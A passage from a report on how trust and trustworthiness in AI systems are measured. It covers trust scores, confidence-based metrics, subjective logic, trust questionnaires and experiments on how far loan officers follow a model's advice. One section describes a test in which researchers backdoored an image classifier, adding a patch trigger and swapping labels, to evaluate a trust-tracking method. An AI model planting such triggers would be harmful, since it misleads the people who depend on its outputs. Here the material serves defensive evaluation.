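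Even a reliable Trust Score would not give the probability that a prediction is right. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means that the model agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. But the best possible classifier also makes mistakes. If 40 in 100 freelance musicians default and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 60, the best prediction for each musician is "repay", which will be wrong for 40 of them. The Trust Score is therefore evidence about whether a prediction is reasonable, which is one part of trustworthiness. The score also depends on the bank's records: if they list refinanced loans as repaid, the model may give a wrong answer that similar past cases support.

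Later methods add other information. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines a case's similarity to its neighbours in each class with the classifier's own output. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023) instead checks whether the image contains features that people would expect given the prediction. When a network detects a person, the method looks for a face, a palm and legs in the same area. This improved the precision of accepted detections by about 20 per cent compared with using the network's confidence alone. Users can easily see why a score is low, but a correct detection could also score low if a wall hid most of the person.

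Ghobrial and colleagues say that the Trust Score measures trust, while their own measure assesses trustworthiness because it checks for characteristics that a person can inspect. Under this report's definitions, both provide evidence about the system.

### Rewarding confidence when the model is right

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from how people judge one another. They assume that people have less trust in someone who gives wrong answers confidently or right answers hesitantly, and cite psychology experiments that support this. They then define the "question-answer trust" of an answer with confidence *c* as

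- *c*^α if the answer is right
- (1 − *c*)^β if the answer is wrong

The exponents α and β control the reward and the penalty, and Wong and colleagues set both to 1. A right answer at 0.9 confidence then scores 0.9, and a wrong one scores 0.1. They average the scores within each category of question, such as pictures of teapots, and then across categories to get a single figure for the model, the NetTrustScore.

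This rule does not reward honest confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*c*

Whenever *p* is above one half, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so the expected score rises with *c*. At *p* = 0.7, an accurate confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a confidence of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. The same exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score, a proper scoring rule, from 0.21 to 0.30.

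The effect appears in the 100 loan predictions from the calibration example, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6.

| Confidence | Average question-answer trust (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original (0.9 and 0.6)** | 0.656 | 0.194 |
| **Corrected to match accuracy (0.8 and 0.65)** | 0.626 | 0.187 |
| **Always 1** | 0.740 | 0.260 |

A bank that chose between these versions by question-answer trust would reject the corrected one and pick the one that claims certainty every time.

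Wong and colleagues suggest raising β in medicine, where wrong answers can harm patients, but this strengthens the incentive to exaggerate confidence. With β = 2 and *p* = 0.7, honest confidence scores an average of 0.517, while full confidence scores 0.70. A wrong answer given with full confidence scores zero whatever β is, so a higher β only lowers the scores of wrong answers given with less than full confidence.

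Wong and colleagues calculated the NetTrustScore for four image classifiers on 2,500 photographs.

| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |
| **MobileNet-V2** | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| **ShuffleNet-V2** | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| **MobileNet-V1** | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |

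The NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does. If ResNet-50 had given every answer with full confidence, its score would have equalled its accuracy of 0.756, which is lower than its actual score of 0.776. With many categories, a network's best guess can have less than an even chance of being right, and overstating confidence in such guesses lowers the score. Overstating confidence only in the other guesses would still raise it. A model that predicts default chooses between two outcomes, so as long as it picks the likelier one, overstating its confidence never lowers its expected score.

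Scoring right and wrong answers separately is more informative. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) found that MobileNet-V2 scored 0.507 on its wrong answers and ResNet-50 only 0.435, because ResNet-50 was more confident when it was wrong. The paper also proposes a "trust matrix", which gives the average score for each combination of correct answer and model's answer. A bank could use it to see how confident its model had been about borrowers who defaulted after the model predicted they would repay.

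The NetTrustScore is a flawed measure of trustworthiness because it mixes accuracy with confidence and rewards some unwarranted confidence. It also doesn't measure trust, since the psychology experiments concerned people's judgements of other people, and nobody judged the four networks.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot distinguish an officer who knows nothing about a model from one who has seen it fail half the time. Both might say that it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

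- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The prior weight *W* determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty, and is usually 2. An opinion's single probability is its belief plus the product of its uncertainty and a base rate, the probability assumed without any evidence. Using a base rate of 0.5 and a prior weight of 2 is equivalent to assuming that every success rate is equally likely before any evidence is seen.

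| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cases** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **8 successes, 2 failures** | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| **80 successes, 20 failures** | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.79 |
| **50 successes, 50 failures** | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The records of ten and 100 cases with the same success rate differ mainly in uncertainty, which is 0.167 for ten cases and 0.020 for 100. The rows with a probability of 0.50 describe the officer who knows nothing and the one who has seen many failures.

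Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of cases, not on whether they are relevant. A thousand loans from a period of low interest rates would reduce it to 0.002, even if rates had since doubled. The numbers summarise a record, and they describe an officer's trust only if she has seen the record and accepts it.

In *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory* (2024), Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues use subjective logic to express calibration. For each class, they sort the predicted probabilities into ten bins and take the midpoint of each bin as its expected success rate. The positive evidence is the number of successes, and the negative evidence is the difference between that number and the number the midpoint implies. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. The midpoint implies 85 successes, so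 the positive evidence is 80 and the negative evidence is 5. With *W* = 2, the belief is 80 / (80 + 5 + 2) = 0.92. The method penalises miscalibration rather than error, so the 20 wrong predictions do not themselves count as negative evidence.

They calculated these opinions while training two image classifiers. Belief in the CIFAR-10 classifier fell to about 0.48 after 20 rounds of training as the network became overconfident, but it stayed near 0.7 when temperature scaling was used. For a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, belief with temperature scaling was steady at about 0.65, with disbelief of about 0.35.

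Most of that disbelief, which is high for an easy task, may come from the bin midpoints. Consider a perfect model tested on 1,000 images of each of ten digits. For the digit 3, it gives a probability of 1 to the 1,000 images of a 3 and 0 to the other 9,000. The midpoint of the top bin is 0.95, which implies 950 successes instead of 1,000 and adds 50 pieces of negative evidence. The midpoint of the bottom bin is 0.05, which implies 450 successes instead of none and adds 450 more. With 1,000 pieces of positive evidence and 500 of negative, the perfect model gets a belief of only 0.67. If the evaluator used the average probability in each bin instead of the midpoint, the belief would be above 0.99.

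### Tracing trust through a network

The Parallel Trust Assessment System (*PaTAS*; Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) applies subjective logic inside a neural network. It runs alongside the network without changing its predictions and assigns each input, weight and neuron an opinion about whether reliable evidence supports it.

PaTAS updates the opinions about weights during training. It counts small adjustments to a weight as positive evidence and large ones as negative, since a weight that still needs large corrections fits the data poorly. It also accounts for how much the developer trusts the training data and its labels.

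When the network makes a prediction, PaTAS passes opinions about the inputs along the network's connections. At each connection, doubt about the weight reduces belief in the input. In a simple version of this rule, if belief in the weight is 0.8 and the input has a belief of 0.9 and no disbelief, the resulting belief is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 becomes uncertainty. Each neuron then averages the evidence from its connections.

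To test the system, Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the MNIST training images by adding a small patch and swapping the labels of 6s and 9s. They specified which pixels and labels PaTAS should treat as untrusted during training. They then ran the trained network on new images, treating every pixel as trusted.

| Test images | Accuracy | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3s without the patch** | 98.0% | 0.884 | 0.116 |
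| **6s without the patch** | 97.6% | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| **6s with the patch** | 1.0% | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The network was almost equally accurate on 3s and 6s without the patch, but PaTAS gave the 6s a much lower belief because the network had learned them partly from corrupted data. An accuracy test on clean images would not have revealed this problem. However, PaTAS gave the same belief to 6s with and without the patch, although the network was nearly always right about those without it and nearly always wrong about those with it.

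In practice, a developer would rarely know which pixels to distrust, so Ouattara and colleagues also derived opinions about the inputs by checking how well each pixel matched the training data. This check alone perfectly separated patched images from clean ones, and the gap in belief between 3s and 6s remained.

PaTAS can also signal that training labels are wrong without using test data. Changing 10 per cent of the training labels lowered belief in the network from 0.998 to 0.682, while test accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 94.7 per cent. With 50 per cent of the labels changed, accuracy fell to 82.8 per cent but belief was still 0.681. PaTAS therefore showed that labels were wrong, but not how many. A simpler method, counting the training labels that contradicted the network's confident predictions, gave a close estimate of 46 per cent when the true share was 50. That method requires the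 evaluator to have kept the training data.

Other methods sometimes detected unusual inputs better than PaTAS did. When a network trained on pictures of clothing was shown handwritten digits, PaTAS distinguished the digits from the clothing with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.805 for the network's ordinary confidence and 0.988 for a method based on distances between features.

The level of belief also depends on the threshold for a large adjustment. On a breast cancer dataset with fully trusted data, changing that threshold moved the final belief from 0.62 to 0.88. Ouattara and colleagues recommend looking for a drop in belief relative to a reference version of the network trained under trusted conditions. The output is closer to an audit of the evidence behind a prediction, and they describe it as "neither a probability of correctness nor an out-of-distribution score". A low belief could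 lead a bank to check whether one branch had supplied bad records, but it would not measure how likely an applicant was to default.

### Logical rules for trust

Some logicians treat trust as a conclusion to derive from a comparison between expected and observed behaviour. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, present a calculus, which is a set of formal rules for deriving one statement from others. Suppose a process should produce an output with probability *a*, and in *n* trials it does so with frequency *f*. The rules allow the conclusion "Trust" if

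|*a* − *f*| ≤ ε(*n*)

and "Untrust" otherwise. The threshold ε(*n*) depends on the number of trials and the application. One option they mention is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which narrows as trials accumulate.

If the bank expects its model to be right 90 per cent of the time, this option gives the following results.

| Test result | Gap from 90% | Threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
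| **8 right out of 10** | 0.10 | 0.186 | Trust |
| **85 right out of 100** | 0.05 | 0.059 | Trust |
| **850 right out of 1,000** | 0.05 | 0.019 | Untrust |
| **98 right out of 100** | 0.08 | 0.059 | Untrust |

"Trust" is easier to reach with a small test because the threshold is wide, whereas subjective logic would report high uncertainty after ten cases. The model in the last row also fails because it is more accurate than expected. That makes sense for checking whether a die is fair, but a bank would want a rule that fails a model only for low accuracy. "Trust" here means that the record is compatible with a stated expectation, which is evidence about trustworthiness under one contract.

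An ordinary statistical test could produce the same table, but the calculus adds rules for combining processes. If a language model summarises files correctly with probability 0.9, and the default model is independently right with probability 0.9, the rules give an expected probability of 0.81 that both are right. The bank can compare that figure with how often both were right in practice. If the same misleading files cause both models to fail, their errors are not independent and 0.81 is wrong. D'Asaro and colleagues also study which reasoning steps preserve a conclusion of trustworthiness.

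BRIO, a software tool based on this line of work, compares a model's outputs with an ideal pattern or compares its outputs for different groups of people. Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*, applied it to a model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. In the data, women defaulted more often than men and younger borrowers more often than older ones. The model's predictions exaggerated both differences but narrowed the difference between foreign and domestic workers.

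BRIO compares groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups get outputs in the same proportions and 1 when their outputs never overlap. If a model approves 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another, the divergence is about 0.014. A threshold of 0.01 would flag this as a possible violation, but a threshold of 0.02 would not. After a warning, BRIO can compare smaller subgroups to see whether another feature, such as education, explains the difference. The bank still has to decide whether that feature is a fair reason to refuse someone.

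A bank may have to repeat such checks whenever it retrains its model. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, consider a lender that trains a second model on the same records and retrains the original on records from a local branch. They treat both new models as copies and define four grades of trustworthy copy by how many of the original's outputs a copy preserves and how closely. Matching the original can be undesirable. In their example, the original performs well but discriminates against some applicants by ethnicity and marital status, so a copy with identical outputs would also discriminate.

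## Questionnaires and interviews about trust

A bank can calculate every trust score without asking its officers anything, so the scores don't show whether the officers trust the model. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, points out that trust can't be observed directly. An officer may follow the model because she trusts it or because her manager told her to. Researchers therefore usually ask people about their trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

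### How researchers build and check a scale

A scale is a set of statements, called items, that people rate, for example from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers use several items because the answer to any single item depends partly on chance and on its wording. They usually average the ratings into a score.

They first check the scale's reliability, which here means the consistency of the answers and not the quality of the model. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If all items vary equally, it is

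α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. If *r* is 0.5, a scale with three items has an alpha of 0.75 and one with 12 items has an alpha of 0.92. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust, since 12 questions about the model's speed could produce one too.

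Researchers use factor analysis to look for hidden variables, or factors, that would explain why some ratings go together. Each item has a loading, which is its correlation with a factor. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings, so two items with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If some such pairs correlate at 0.9 and others at 0.4, one factor is not enough. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers search for a suitable number of factors, while in confirmatory factor analysis they test a number they chose beforehand.

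Finally, researchers check validity, or whether the scale measures what they intend. Scores should correlate with related attitudes and change when the thing people are rating changes. If loan officers saw the track records of a good and a poor default-prediction model and gave both the same score on a trust scale, the bank would have reason to doubt the scale.

### The most common scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998; published as a journal article in 2000) describes the scale that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. The researchers used dictionaries, earlier questionnaires and the judgements of seven graduate students to compile a list of 96 words. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people compared pairs of the 30 most relevant words.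 The researchers sorted these 30 words into 12 groups by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes reliability and honesty but also friendship and love.

Five of the 12 items are about distrust. They cover whether the system is deceptive, underhanded or harmful, and whether the person is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven cover whether the system is dependable and reliable, has integrity and provides security, and whether the person trusts it, has confidence in it and is familiar with it.

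Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because words' ratings for trust and for distrust had a correlation of −0.95. However, they calculated that correlation across words, not across people rating a system. It shows that a word such as "honesty" counts towards trust and against distrust, but a person might still both trust and distrust the same system. Nobody in the study used the finished statements to rate a system, and Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and asked others to validate it.

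Later researchers found faults in the scale. Robert Hoffman and his colleagues, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), object that the first four items seem to be the same question and that nobody has explained what integrity means in a machine. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found that the familiarity item correlated with the total score at only 0.33 to 0.39, which is unsurprising, since an officer can be very familiar with a bad model. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues report in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that ratings on the scale skew positive, so a score of 4 out of 7 may not be neutral.

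### Later scales

Most later scales draw on this one and overlap heavily with it, as Miller notes. They differ in length and in how much they cover distrust.

| Scale | Items | Items expressing distrust | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jian and colleagues** | 12 | 5 | Integrity, security, familiarity |
| **Madsen and Gregor (2000)** | 25 | 0 | Understanding, faith, personal attachment |
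| **Hoffman and colleagues** | 8 | 1 | Predictability, speed, comparison with a novice |
| **McGrath and colleagues** | 3 | 0 | Nothing beyond confidence, reliability and trust |

Hoffman and colleagues designed their scale for systems that explain their outputs and people who have already used the system for some time. One item asks whether the person can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". An officer who rightly expects the model to be correct 90 times in 100 has to disagree, so her accurate expectation lowers her score. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the scale is reliable because its items resemble those of other reliable scales. This is weak evidence, because a scale's consistency depends on its particular items and on who answers them.

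*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used items adapted partly from Hoffman's work in a simulated loan-approval task. Participants made 15 decisions with each AI system. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations influenced novices the most, while experts' trust more closely matched the quality of the systems, a difference that the averages alone would not have shown.

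Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because most studies measure it only at the end and so miss how it changes. Answering 12 questions after every loan would interrupt the officer's work, which is why McGrath and colleagues created their three-item version. In one of their experiments, the average rating was 5.22 for an AI assistant that had performed well and 2.66 for one that had performed badly. The scale's alpha was 0.97, which by the formula above implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the items, so people were in effect answering the same question three times. The short scale also cannot distinguish an officer who distrusts the model from one with no opinion, since both would give low ratings.

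### One score or two

Scharowski and colleagues tested the 12-item scale in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 participants. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, and rated the AI on the scale after each one. One of the two systems worked well and the other did not. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

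The scale distinguished good systems from bad ones. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. The results for the car were similar. Scharowski and colleagues then compared a one-factor model, running from distrust to trust, with a model that treated trust and distrust as separate factors.

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Desired value |
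|---|---|---|---|
| **RMSEA** | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| **SRMR** | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or less |
| **CFI** | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or more |

RMSEA and SRMR measure the mismatch between the correlations a model predicts and those in the data. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. The one-factor model failed on all three measures. The two-factor model fitted much better, although its RMSEA was still too high.

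Trust and distrust scores had a strong negative correlation (−0.70) but were far from perfect opposites. Positive emotions also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17). Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report both scores and never combine them.

To merge the items into one score, a researcher reverses each distrust rating by subtracting it from 8, then averages all 12 ratings. The merged score can hide a difference that matters to the bank. Suppose two officers rate the default model.

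| | Average of 7 trust items | Average of 5 distrust items | Distrust reversed | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First officer** | 5 | 4 | 4 | (7 × 5 + 5 × 4) / 12 = 4.58 |
| **Second officer** | 4 | 2.6 | 5.4 | (7 × 4 + 5 × 5.4) / 12 = 4.58 |

The first officer trusts the model more than the second does but is also warier of it, perhaps because she has seen it both succeed and fail. The second trusts it moderately and has few suspicions, perhaps because she has hardly used it. The first may need to know which predictions to doubt, and the second may need to see the model's record.

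The second factor could, however, come from the wording of the items. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive. Some people misread negative items or answer them carelessly, which can make those items group together regardless of their content. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with scales for usability and website design, but argue that theory gives independent reasons to separate trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept a single score, partly because they could not rule out an effect of wording.

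The theoretical evidence for treating trust and distrust as two dimensions is limited. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) favours two dimensions but reports that work on them has mostly repeated common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems and distrusts it to find scientific papers. But these are two contracts, and one dimension is enough to describe someone who could have high trust under one and low trust under the other. The items in the 12-item scale refer to "the system", so the answers mix the two contracts.

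Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding items such as "I am not confident in the model", which is worded negatively but describes a lack of trust rather than distrust. If answers to these items correlated with answers to the distrust items, the wording would be the more likely cause. Until this is settled, reporting trust and distrust scores separately is safer, because readers cannot recover them from a combined score.

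### Scales for language models

Scales for trust in language models often include emotional attachment, which would be odd to ask about for a model that predicts loan defaults. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a six-item scale with two factors. The first, "closeness", includes sharing worries about one's wellbeing with a model. They call the second "reliance", though it records what people say they do, not what they actually do. The two factors had a correlation of 0.94 in the confirmatory analysis, so people who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. They kept both factors because theory separates emotional from reasoned trust, and because the two were related somewhat differently to other traits.

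*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) found the same two kinds of trust, with a lower correlation of 0.78 between them. Its participants rated AI agents on scales between pairs of opposite words. This format avoids separate negative statements, but it relies on the assumption that the two ends are opposites, so participants cannot report both high trust and high distrust.

Other researchers started from ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust between people. None of the studies below found all three as separate factors.

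- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that benevolence and integrity formed one factor and competence another. Its other two factors were emotional trust and perceived risk.
- *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.966 between benevolence and integrity, and so combined them.
- *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 items. Those on benevolence and integrity went mainly with competence, so the researchers dropped them and kept ten items, which measure usefulness, relationship and transparency.

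The differences may come from the items, the translation or the respondents, and the studies cannot show which. The results suggest that people don't judge a language model's goodwill separately from its other qualities, though they might do so with a colleague. Including perceived risk as a factor is also questionable. Under Lee and See's definition, risk is a condition for trust, so an officer who sees that a loan is risky doesn't necessarily trust the model less.

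### Reworded items and single questions

Researchers often adapt an existing scale to their own study. Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of publications do so, according to Scharowski and colleagues. People judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so even replacing "the system" with "the AI" can affect their answers, and researchers should check a scale again after changing it. *The persuasive power of large language models* did this after putting the names of particular AI systems into its items.

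Some changes to a questionnaire alter what people are rating. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of the 12-item scale in which one statement was "The explanation provides security" instead of "The system provides security", though a technical error kept participants from seeing that statement. An explanation can deserve trust because it reveals that the model is untrustworthy. For example, an officer who learns from an explanation that the model misread an applicant's income could rate the explanation highly and still distrust the prediction.

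Other researchers ask a single question. Scharowski and colleagues advise against this for complicated attitudes, because a single answer is more affected by chance and researchers cannot check it for consistency with other items. Still, a single question can name the contract. If asked "How much do you trust the model to predict first-year defaults among salaried applicants?", the officer knows more precisely what to rate than if given the statement "The system has integrity." A bank could ask the specific question after each batch of loans and use a longer scale at the start and end.

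### General attitudes to AI

Surveys of the public usually ask about AI or language models in general. Visser and colleagues distinguish trust in a particular decision, in a type of AI and in AI as a whole, and a measure of one may predict another poorly.

De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States in 2024, of whom 479 had never used a language model. On a trust scale from 6 to 30, users averaged 14.55 and non-users 7.42. The non-users' low scores may reflect a lack of experience rather than distrust, because one item is about spending a lot of time improving prompts, and someone who has never written a prompt can only disagree. De Duro and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot measure whether a user trusts one company's model more than another's, because the items do not name a model.

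An experiment by McGrath and colleagues shows that people's general attitude to machines can be a poor predictor of their trust in a particular system. Participants first rated their tendency to trust machines. Some then read about a medical app that had performed well, and others about one that had performed badly. The two groups had almost the same average tendency to trust machines, 4.61 and 4.67 out of 7, but their average trust in the app was 4.66 and 2.66. The correlation between general tendency and trust in the app was 0.53 in the group that read about the good app and −0.09 in the other. With 45 people in each group, these correlations are imprecise, but the gap in trust is large. Similarly, a survey showing that most people distrust AI would not tell a bank whether its officers trusted the default model.

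### Whether trust should have a number

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, question whether any number can represent trust. They ask what a 5 on a 7-point scale means, and whether the difference between 5 and 6 is the same as that between 4 and 5. The same rating may also mean something different when the worst outcome is a delay than when it is a death. They argue that even if one way of explaining predictions gets a higher average trust rating than another, it is unclear what a designer should do with that result.

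Even when an experiment only compares groups, the spacing between points on the rating scale matters because it can change which group has the higher average. Suppose two officers in one group both rate the model 4, and two in another group rate it 1 and 6. The averages are 4 and 3.5. If the step from 5 to 6 is really three times as large as each of the others, the 6 should count as 8, and the second group's average rises to 4.5, above the first group's. If the second group had instead given ratings of 5 and 6, its average would be higher with any spacing. Researchers should therefore report how the ratings are distributed as well as their average.

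The objection is strongest when researchers want to know whether trust is appropriate, because nobody can say which rating out of 7 matches a model that is right 90 times in 100. The bank could instead ask the officer, "Out of 100 salaried applicants, for how many will the model be right?" and compare her answer with the test results. However, this measures only her expectation, and she may expect 90 right answers and still be unwilling to risk a loan on the model.

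Benk and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop trying to measure trust and instead study things that support it, such as whether explanations are useful and whether people can challenge the system. Designers can act on these more easily. But a bank that measured only these would not find out whether its officers expected too much of the model.

### What interviews add

In an interview, an officer can say what she trusts the model to do and why. Suppose the bank interviews the two officers with merged scores of 4.58. The first says the model is good on salaried applicants but has missed several defaults among the self-employed. She has different attitudes under two contracts, so the bank should ask about each separately. The second officer's trust is in the vendor. She says she has seen only a dozen of the model's predictions, but that the vendor's fraud software has always worked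 well.

Interviews can also reveal how people understand a questionnaire. De Duro and colleagues included the item "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" in theirs. They expected agreement to indicate low trust, but people who agreed tended to score higher on the rest of the scale. They suggest that people responded only to the first half of the sentence. It's also possible that people meant both halves, and trust the model but still check its work. Asking a few of them to think aloud while answering would help decide between these explanations.

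However, people cannot always report what caused their attitude. For example, participants in Li and Aral's experiment may not have noticed that the links were raising their trust. An officer may also hide her doubts if her manager conducts the interview. Because interviews take time, a bank will usually hold only a few. These can show that some officers trust the vendor more than the model, but not how many do.

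## Experiments that measure how far people follow a system

Many researchers record what people do with a system's advice, because a loan officer who hides her doubts about the system from an interviewer may still reveal them when she decides on a loan. Researchers usually choose tasks with known answers so they can also check whether people were right to follow the advice.

### Deciding before and after the advice

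In the standard procedure, a loan officer reads an application and decides whether to lend. She then sees the model's prediction and makes a final decision, which may differ from her first. Psychologists developed this design to study how people use advice from other people, with a "judge" who decides and an "advisor" who only recommends.

The first decision shows what the officer would have done alone. Without it, researchers who see her agree with a correct prediction cannot tell whether the prediction changed her mind or confirmed what she already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add that the difference matters ethically, because someone who gives up a right decision after wrong advice is in a different position from someone who would have been wrong anyway.

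Other researchers show the application and the prediction together and record a single decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, favour this concurrent design because in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before consulting the system. They also warn that people may cling to their first answer. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first decision. Four used the concurrent design, including two that used both.

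Researchers can also estimate the missing first decision. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a statistical model, built by Tejeda and colleagues, that uses only people's final decisions to infer how much they rely on advice. Tejeda and colleagues checked the model's predictions in experiments where people classified photographs.

### Measures of following

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of first decisions that people change to match the advice, counting only those that differed from it.

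For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent, the model estimates 12 per cent, and she settles on 18 per cent. She has moved 12 of the 18 percentage points between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 12 / 18 = 0.67. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its figure. The formula ignores direction, so the result would also be 0.67 if she had moved away from the model's figure, to 42 per cent. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

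In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played an online game in which they made forecasts about city services, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When two AI sources gave advice, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. Someone who began at 30 and saw both sources recommend 60 would have ended at about 50. Earlier research on human advice also found that people only partly revise their judgements.

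None of these measures shows whether it was right to follow the advice. Researchers therefore also count over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues propose two fractions that use the first decision as well:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right
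- relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right decision / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They exclude cases where the person's first decision matches the model's advice, because we can't tell in those cases whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment.

### One hundred loans

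Suppose three loan officers each decide on the same 100 past loans. Each is right on 70 of them before seeing the model's prediction. The model is right on 80, and its errors are independent of theirs.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Officer wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

Each officer initially disagrees with the model on 38 loans, and the model is right on 24 of them and wrong on 14. Officer A switches to the model's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where it is right and keeps the original decision in seven of the 14 where it is wrong. Officer B always switches. Officer C switches in only 11 of the 24 cases and keeps her original decision in all 14. None of them changes a decision that the model agrees with.

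| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right final decisions** | 56 + 18 + 7 = 81% | 56 + 24 = 80% | 56 + 11 + 14 = 81% |
| **Agreement fraction** | 87% | 100% | 73% |
| **Switch fraction** | 25 / 38 = 66% | 100% | 11 / 38 = 29% |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 18 / 24 = 0.75 | 1 | 11 / 24 = 0.46 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 7 / 14 = 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The officers are almost equally accurate, and with only 100 loans a one-point gap could easily be chance, but their two reliance fractions differ clearly. The bank gains nothing from Officer B's judgement, since the model alone would give the same decisions. Officer C catches every model mistake that she would not have made herself, but she also rejects much of the model's helpful advice.

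The fractions also show whether an officer can tell good advice from bad. Officer A switches in 75 per cent of the cases where the model is right and in 50 per cent of those where it is wrong. If she had switched just as often but at random, she would have been right on about 77 loans instead of 81.

Over-reliance can be calculated in more than one way. Officer A ends up with the model's wrong answer on 13 loans, seven where she gave up a right decision and six where she had already been wrong. Dividing all 13 by the model's 20 mistakes gives 65 per cent. Raees and Papangelis's formula counts only the seven and divides them by the 38 disagreements, which gives 18 per cent. Readers can compare two studies' figures only if both used the same formula.

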